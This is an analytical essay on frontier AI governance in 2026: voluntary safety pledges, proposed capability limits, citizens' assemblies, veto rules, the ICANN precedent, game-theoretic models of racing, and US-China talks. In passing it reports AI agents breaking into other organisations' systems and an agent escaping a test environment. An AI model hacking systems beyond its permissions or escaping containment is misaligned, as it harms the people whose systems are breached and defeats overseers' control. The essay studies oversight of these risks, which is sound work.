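On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with Brockman for OpenAI, signed a one-page *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* alongside President Trump. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor. An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

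That committee's independence depends on who elects the board, but the pledge treats Meta and Anthropic alike. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can replace any director who displeases him. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has somewhat more protection because it consists of two directors whom the trust appears to have chosen.

No public authority can enforce the safety agreement between the White House and major AI developers. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers and so might have a case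 against one that broke a public promise. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but Görgen notes that the board had no defined members, timetable or powers.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the pledge as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but accepts that it leaves other questions open. With Congress deadlocked, a voluntary promise was also the only kind available that month. The companies still have to obey ordinary law, and a legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's anti-hacking statute. This gives a court more power over the company than the pledge gives anyone.

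OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also planning a standards body of their own, which they hope to launch by early 2027. One of its jobs would be to define how companies report incidents. Görgen thinks the three companies have not earned that role. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, and told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox.

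### Limits that companies would set for one another

Two months after the pledge, Altman and Brockman made a stricter proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold.

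OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N words (or fragments of words), its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The measure is attractive because rivals could all run it on the same hidden text and compare a single number. However, companies train their models further after the models have learned to predict text, and this later training can make a model much better at planning or hacking without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build something far more dangerous. The limits are also about how models compare with people, which perplexity does not measure directly.

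Nobody would enforce the limits as they stand. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't set the first threshold, name anyone to check compliance or specify any consequences. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It says that pausing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, came "at a real competitive cost". The same day OpenAI made its statement, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes both announcements. Both companies adopted these restraints voluntarily and can lift them without anyone else's approval.

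OpenAI has asked for outside involvement before. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, "and not just made by AI labs". In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards with common measurements and a shared way of reporting incidents, and for the United States to lead. The November statement leaves it to society to decide how far AI should surpass people, but proposes no way for society to do so.

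### A global citizens' assembly

One outside check could be a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both governments and AI companies. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose this in the Noema magazine essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). They begin by noting that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September that AI was moving too fast but continued developing it.

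AI companies deciding whether to slow down have been compared to hunters in a *stag hunt*. The hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay in position, but each can leave and catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. Suppose slowing down together is worth 10 to each company, racing ahead is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while another company races is worth nothing. A company should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all the others will. With one rival, it needs just over 40% confidence in that rival. With five rivals who decide independently, it needs about 83% confidence in each, because 0.83⁵ is about 0.4.

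Landemore and Tang therefore want to raise confidence rather than impose a world authority. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, which would provide evidence of who is keeping to the agreed pace. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival company has little reason to trust their findings, and a rival government has even less. The assembly would give an account that all sides could believe.

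Citizens' assemblies usually choose their members by lottery, adjusted so that the group matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Over several weekends, the members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the evidence in small groups, and vote on recommendations. A lottery makes it hard to bribe members in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. Whoever picks the experts still has a lot of influence over what members hear, much as Safe{Wallet} did over what Bybit's signers saw.

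The main objection to a global citizens' assembly is that nobody would have to obey it. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country replace its constitutional ban on most abortions. The government put the question to a referendum, which passed with 66% of the vote. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of 150 citizens on climate change "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. The members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. No world government exists to hold a referendum on a global assembly's proposals. If its 100 seats were allocated by population, about four would go to Americans and 17 to people in China, who could hardly contradict their government safely. That would give the US government an easy excuse to ignore the result.

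The stag hunt may also be too optimistic a model. If a company thinks that winning the race is worth 12 instead of 4, it prefers to race even when it fully trusts the others to cooperate. In that case a credible witness can't help, and only a penalty would change the company's choice.

### Votes inside the development process

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (May 2026) takes a more technical approach, based on *social choice theory*, the mathematics of combining people's preferences into one decision. It treats an AI system as a voting rule. The system receives a request X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n groups, and produces an answer

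Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ).

Researchers can then test the system much as they would test an election method. One test is *participation*, which requires that a group never get a worse answer because it stated its preferences. An auditor could run many requests with and without a group's preferences and count how often the group gets a worse answer when they are included. Another is *unanimity*, which requires that the system not give an answer if every group prefers another available one. Equal treatment alone is too weak a test, since a system that ignores every group passes it.

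The same theory offers procedures for decisions made before release. Suppose five groups have to agree on the highest acceptable rate of some dangerous error, and propose 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%. The average is 4.2%, and the median, or middle value, is 3%. If the last group exaggerates and proposes 50%, the average rises to 12.2% but the median stays at 3%, so groups have little to gain from exaggerating if the median is used. Choosing several measures and their thresholds at once, with guarantees of fairness, is still an unsolved problem.

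The theoretical model does not count the company among the voters, which is a problem for shared control. The simplification is reasonable in a theory that deliberately proposes no institutions, but the company decides what f is, so it can also decide which groups to consult and whether to keep consulting them. A chief executive could hold a fair vote on error rates and then release a different AI model. For the result to bind the company, someone outside it would need the legal or physical power to stop the release.

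### ICANN as a precedent

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, has given outsiders that kind of power for years. Its board has 16 voting members. A nominating committee drawn from different parts of the internet community picks eight, and the bodies that deal with addresses, national domains and general domains pick two each. Representatives of ordinary users pick one, and the chief executive holds the last seat. Governments can advise the board but have no vote.

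For its first 18 years, ICANN worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to authorise changes to the root of the domain name system. In 2014 the department said it would give up this role, on condition that no government or group of governments took it over. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract ended on 1 October 2016.

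To replace the restraint that the contract had provided, ICANN's new bylaws let five groups, including one for governments, together reject its budget, remove individual directors or, if four of the five agree, recall the whole board. The groups can enforce these rights in court in California. OpenAI's directors had a comparable legal right in 2023, but ICANN's staff could not have defeated the groups' rights by walking out, because the world's networks would still have used the same root.

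The proposed sale of the .org registry tested the arrangement. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the company that ran .org to a private equity firm, Ethos Capital, for $1.135 billion. More than 10 million addresses ended in .org, many of them belonging to charities, which feared higher prices and censorship. The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. After five months of protest and a letter from California's attorney general urging refusal, ICANN's board withheld consent on 30 April 2020, and the sale collapsed. The board objected to putting a profit-making owner in charge and to the $360 million of debt the registry would take on.

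It is less clear that ordinary users had much influence on ICANN's decision to refuse the sale. In 2019 ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices, although almost all of the thousands of public comments opposed this. It refused the sale only after intervention by California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN because it is a Californian charity. As at OpenAI, outsiders were most successful when a public official with power over a nonprofit took their side.

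The contract worked because the registry could not do business without its entry in ICANN's directory. An AI company similarly depends on chips and data centres, so a supplier's contract could require an outside body's consent before the company changed hands or weakened its safety committee. That would resemble the mutual vetoes Forethought wants in contracts between companies and governments, with a body like ICANN in the government's place. The supplier would have to be willing to cut off one of its largest customers if the company went ahead despite a refusal.

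## Whether shared control can act in time and keep its members

ICANN's board took more than five months to decide on the sale of .org. The delay did little harm, because the registry kept working and its owner could not sell it without the board's consent. Partners in a shared AI system might have to decide within hours, and a partner that lost patience could leave and build its own system.

### Why each veto makes change harder

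In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a *veto player* as a person or group that must agree before a policy can change. A veto player accepts a proposal only if it prefers the proposal to the current policy. Because every veto player must accept a change, adding another can rule out some changes but can never make new ones possible.

Suppose some members of an AI project want to tighten its limit of 10²⁷ operations on training runs. Members A, B and C prefer limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Each accepts any limit that is closer to its preference than the present one, measured in powers of ten. All three accept anything between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, so they could agree to cut the limit almost a hundredfold. If D joins and prefers 10²⁶·⁵, it will reject anything below 10²⁶, and the largest possible cut will be about tenfold. If E joins and prefers a looser limit of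 10²⁸, no cut can pass because E will reject all of them.

A new member that agreed with B would have made no difference, so the distance between members' preferences matters more than the number of members. This is a reason to prefer a small club of close allies, although it would also provide fewer independent judgements.

Whoever writes the proposals has an advantage too. If only A, B and C had vetoes, A could propose a limit just above 10²⁵, or C could propose 10²⁶, and in either case the other two would accept. In MacAskill's plan the United States would run the project from day to day, so it would probably write most of the proposals.

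### Vetoes at the UN and in Poland

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, on subjects including Gaza, Sudan and weapons in space. The United States vetoed six drafts about the war in Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025, and all fourteen other members voted for each of the last three. The Council still passed more than 40 resolutions in 2024, but many renewed existing missions or sanctions.

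The Sejm, the parliament of Poland–Lithuania, gave every deputy a veto, known as the *liberum veto*. If 200 deputies each have an independent 1% chance of objecting, at least one will object 87% of the time. In 1652 one deputy's objection ended a session for the first time, and later objections could also cancel everything a session had already passed. About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one Sejm passed any laws.

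Foreign governments needed to bribe only one deputy to block a decision. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to keep the Polish constitution as it was. Nobles could sometimes avoid the veto by forming a confederation, whose Sejm decided by majority. The Sejm abolished the veto in 1791, but Russia, Prussia and Austria had already taken almost a third of the country, and they took the rest by 1795.

### What happens if nobody agrees

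The effect of a veto depends on what happens if the members don't reach a decision. UN Security Council sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so any permanent member can keep them in force by vetoing a resolution to lift them. But the Council had to renew the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, although 13 of the 15 members voted for it, and the panel closed a month later.

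The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran designed it so that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a veto of that vote would let them return. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. This didn't end the dispute, because Russia and China denied that the return was valid.

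A charter for shared AI could use the same idea. If permission for a training run expired after 30 days, the run would stop unless members agreed to renew it. If stopping the run required a new decision instead, a deadlock would let it continue even if most members thought it was dangerous. For an action that nobody can undo, such as releasing model weights, requiring agreement before acting is clearly the better default.

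But stopping is not always safe. As with expiring chip rules, a member could refuse to renew permission until the others gave it something it wanted. A deadlock that stopped a joint AI project would also leave outside rivals free to advance, much as deadlock kept Poland's army small and its taxes low while its neighbours grew stronger. Stopping by default therefore works best if the project has a monopoly or a long lead. Like the baseline ruleset for chips, a charter could let existing models keep running during a deadlock.

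In an emergency, even members who agree may not answer in time. If each of five governments has an independent 90% chance of answering within an hour, all five will do so only 59% of the time, but at least three will do so 99% of the time. So a unanimity rule that works for planning next year's training run could fail during a cyberattack.

### Whether a member gains by leaving

A project that decides quickly may still collapse if one member can do better alone. Aarne and Petrie model this with two equally strong rivals that have agreed to limit their AI development. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both keep the agreement. If one secretly breaks it, the other abandons it too once it finds out, and they race.

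The race ends in catastrophe with probability p, which is worth 0 to both. Otherwise one side wins, which is worth U, and the loser gets 0. If the side that broke the agreement first has a chance w of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, breaking it is worth

U(1 − p)w.

Both sides should keep the agreement as long as this is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a U of up to 1.5 and a p of at least 10%. A state that valued land and resources in proportion to their quantity would put U between 2 and 10, and one content with what it had would put it near 1. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They use a higher figure because a race would be riskier than a world that might cooperate, and because the survey probably left out lesser catastrophes such as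 a war between great powers.

With these numbers, 1.35w has to be less than 1, so w has to be below about 0.74. The main text of their report allows a chance of winning of up to 75%, which is just outside the limit. At 75%, breaking the agreement is worth 1.0125, slightly more than keeping it. (The main text also describes U as at least 1.5, where the appendix correctly has at most 1.5.)

If the race is dangerous enough, even a state that is certain to win should keep the agreement. Setting w to 1 gives U(1 − p) < 1, which rearranges to

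p > 1 − 1/U.

Aarne and Petrie print this condition as p > 1/U, which is equivalent only when U = 2. For U = 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% and theirs is 67%, so their version requires a higher risk than the agreement needs. The mistake matters more for U = 3, where the correct threshold is 67% and theirs is 33%. A 40% risk of catastrophe satisfies the printed condition, but a state certain to win would get 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 by breaking the agreement and only 1 by keeping it. Aarne and Petrie point out that the result is unrealistic at the extreme, because a state sure of winning could give up some of its lead to make the race safer.

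The table shows how low w must be for both sides to keep the agreement.

| Value of winning (U) | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | Any | Any |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | Any |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | Any |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% | 83% |

The value of winning, U, affects the limit most. When p is 10%, raising U from 1.5 to 2 lowers the limit from 74% to 56%. With U at 2, p must be about a third for the limit to reach 75%.

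A stable agreement may still never begin. Suppose that U is 1.5, p is 10% and the first side to race wins 70% of the time. A state that starts late has an expected payoff of 0.41, compared with 0.68 if both start together. As in the stag hunt, a state that expects its rival to race will therefore race too, although both would prefer the agreement.

### What faster detection can do

Detecting cheating sooner reduces the cheater's head start, and with it the cheater's chance of winning, w. But if two equal rivals start racing at the same moment, each wins half the time, so detection can't bring w below 50%. Detection can therefore save an agreement only if U(1 − p) is between 1 and 2. A state gains nothing by cheating if the value is below 1, even if it is sure to win, and it gains by racing if the value is above 2, even if its rival notices immediately. With Aarne and Petrie's numbers, U(1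 − p) is 1.35, so detection could decide whether the agreement lasts.

Suppose, for illustration, that each month of secret work adds four percentage points to the cheat's chance of winning. Starting from 50%, the cheat would reach the 74% limit in six months. If U were 2, it would reach the 56% limit in about six weeks. If automation made research ten times faster, those times would shrink to about 18 days and four days. Yearly inspections would be too infrequent in all of these cases. Whatever the true monthly figure, faster research leaves less time to catch a cheat.

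The other side must also be able to respond, so Aarne and Petrie expect monitoring, which keeps w near 50%, to be more stable than chip-enforced rules.

Monitoring has its own danger because both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, all of which they could immediately turn to banned methods if the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie note that this could make the race more dangerous, but in their model that danger also gives both sides more reason to avoid a race. They add that monitoring would not be enough if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could react, though in 2025 they did not consider this particularly plausible.

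### What the model leaves out

Assuming that losing to a rival is as bad as catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state would probably rather be dominated by a rival than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on w falls from 74% to 68%.

Real states are also unequal. With a U of 1.5 and a p of 10%, a leader with an 80% chance of winning can expect 1.08 from a race, so it would refuse an equal agreement worth 1. It would agree only if p were above about 17% or the weaker side offered it more. The weaker side can expect only 0.27 from a race, so it could concede a lot and still do better than by racing. This supports MacAskill's idea of giving the United States a large share of the votes, as long as its partners keep the few rights they care about most.

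A country's leader makes these choices, and one who hoped to use AI to stay in power for life might value winning at 3 even if the public valued it at 1.2. At that value, a race between equals beats cooperation unless the leader thinks the chance of catastrophe is above a third. The leader will act on their own estimate of that chance, which may be much lower than the experts'. If each of a project's five members has a 10% chance of getting a leader like this, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

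Monitors can also raise false alarms. If they raise a serious one in 1% of months, there is a 45% chance of at least one within five years. In the model, any detected violation ends the agreement, but real states have milder responses, such as asking for an extra inspection. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could win back some trust by accepting more intrusive checks for a while, though its rivals might still wonder what else it was hiding.

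### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are the most likely rivals, and neither has accepted limits like those in the model. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed AI during trade consultations that September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

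After Xi's state visit later that month, each government published its own list of agreements. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published almost the same sentences but promised the exchange "by" November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

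Before the next summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover shared testing methods and direct warnings of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. By contrast, the memorandum that set up the US–Soviet hotline in 1963 specified the cable's route and the teleprinters at each end.

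Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to the official Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account does not mention joint guardrails (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

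Bessent claimed a more specific agreement the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he described the rule as covering any "major military operation", which could leave out a single drone strike. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how it would work. Written commitments on this subject are possible, since in November 2024 the White House published a summary of a meeting between Xi and Joe Biden saying that humans should control the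 decision to use nuclear weapons.

| Meeting | In writing | Only said |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | What the dialogue and the channel would cover |
| November 2026 | Xi's call for human control of AI, in China's account | "Joint guardrails", and humans in military decisions |

Even if put in writing, Bessent's rule would not create shared control, because a president who personally ordered an AI-run attack would satisfy it without anyone else's consent. The incident channel could lower p by making each side less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack. It would do little to lower w, since a state secretly breaking an agreement would not report it. Lowering w takes inspections or evidence from the chips themselves, and neither government's September list includes either.

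Countries at the United Nations have also found it easier to agree to talk than to bind themselves. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, neither of which can bind a state. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further and called in writing for compulsory testing, but nobody has yet agreed to follow the rules they want. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
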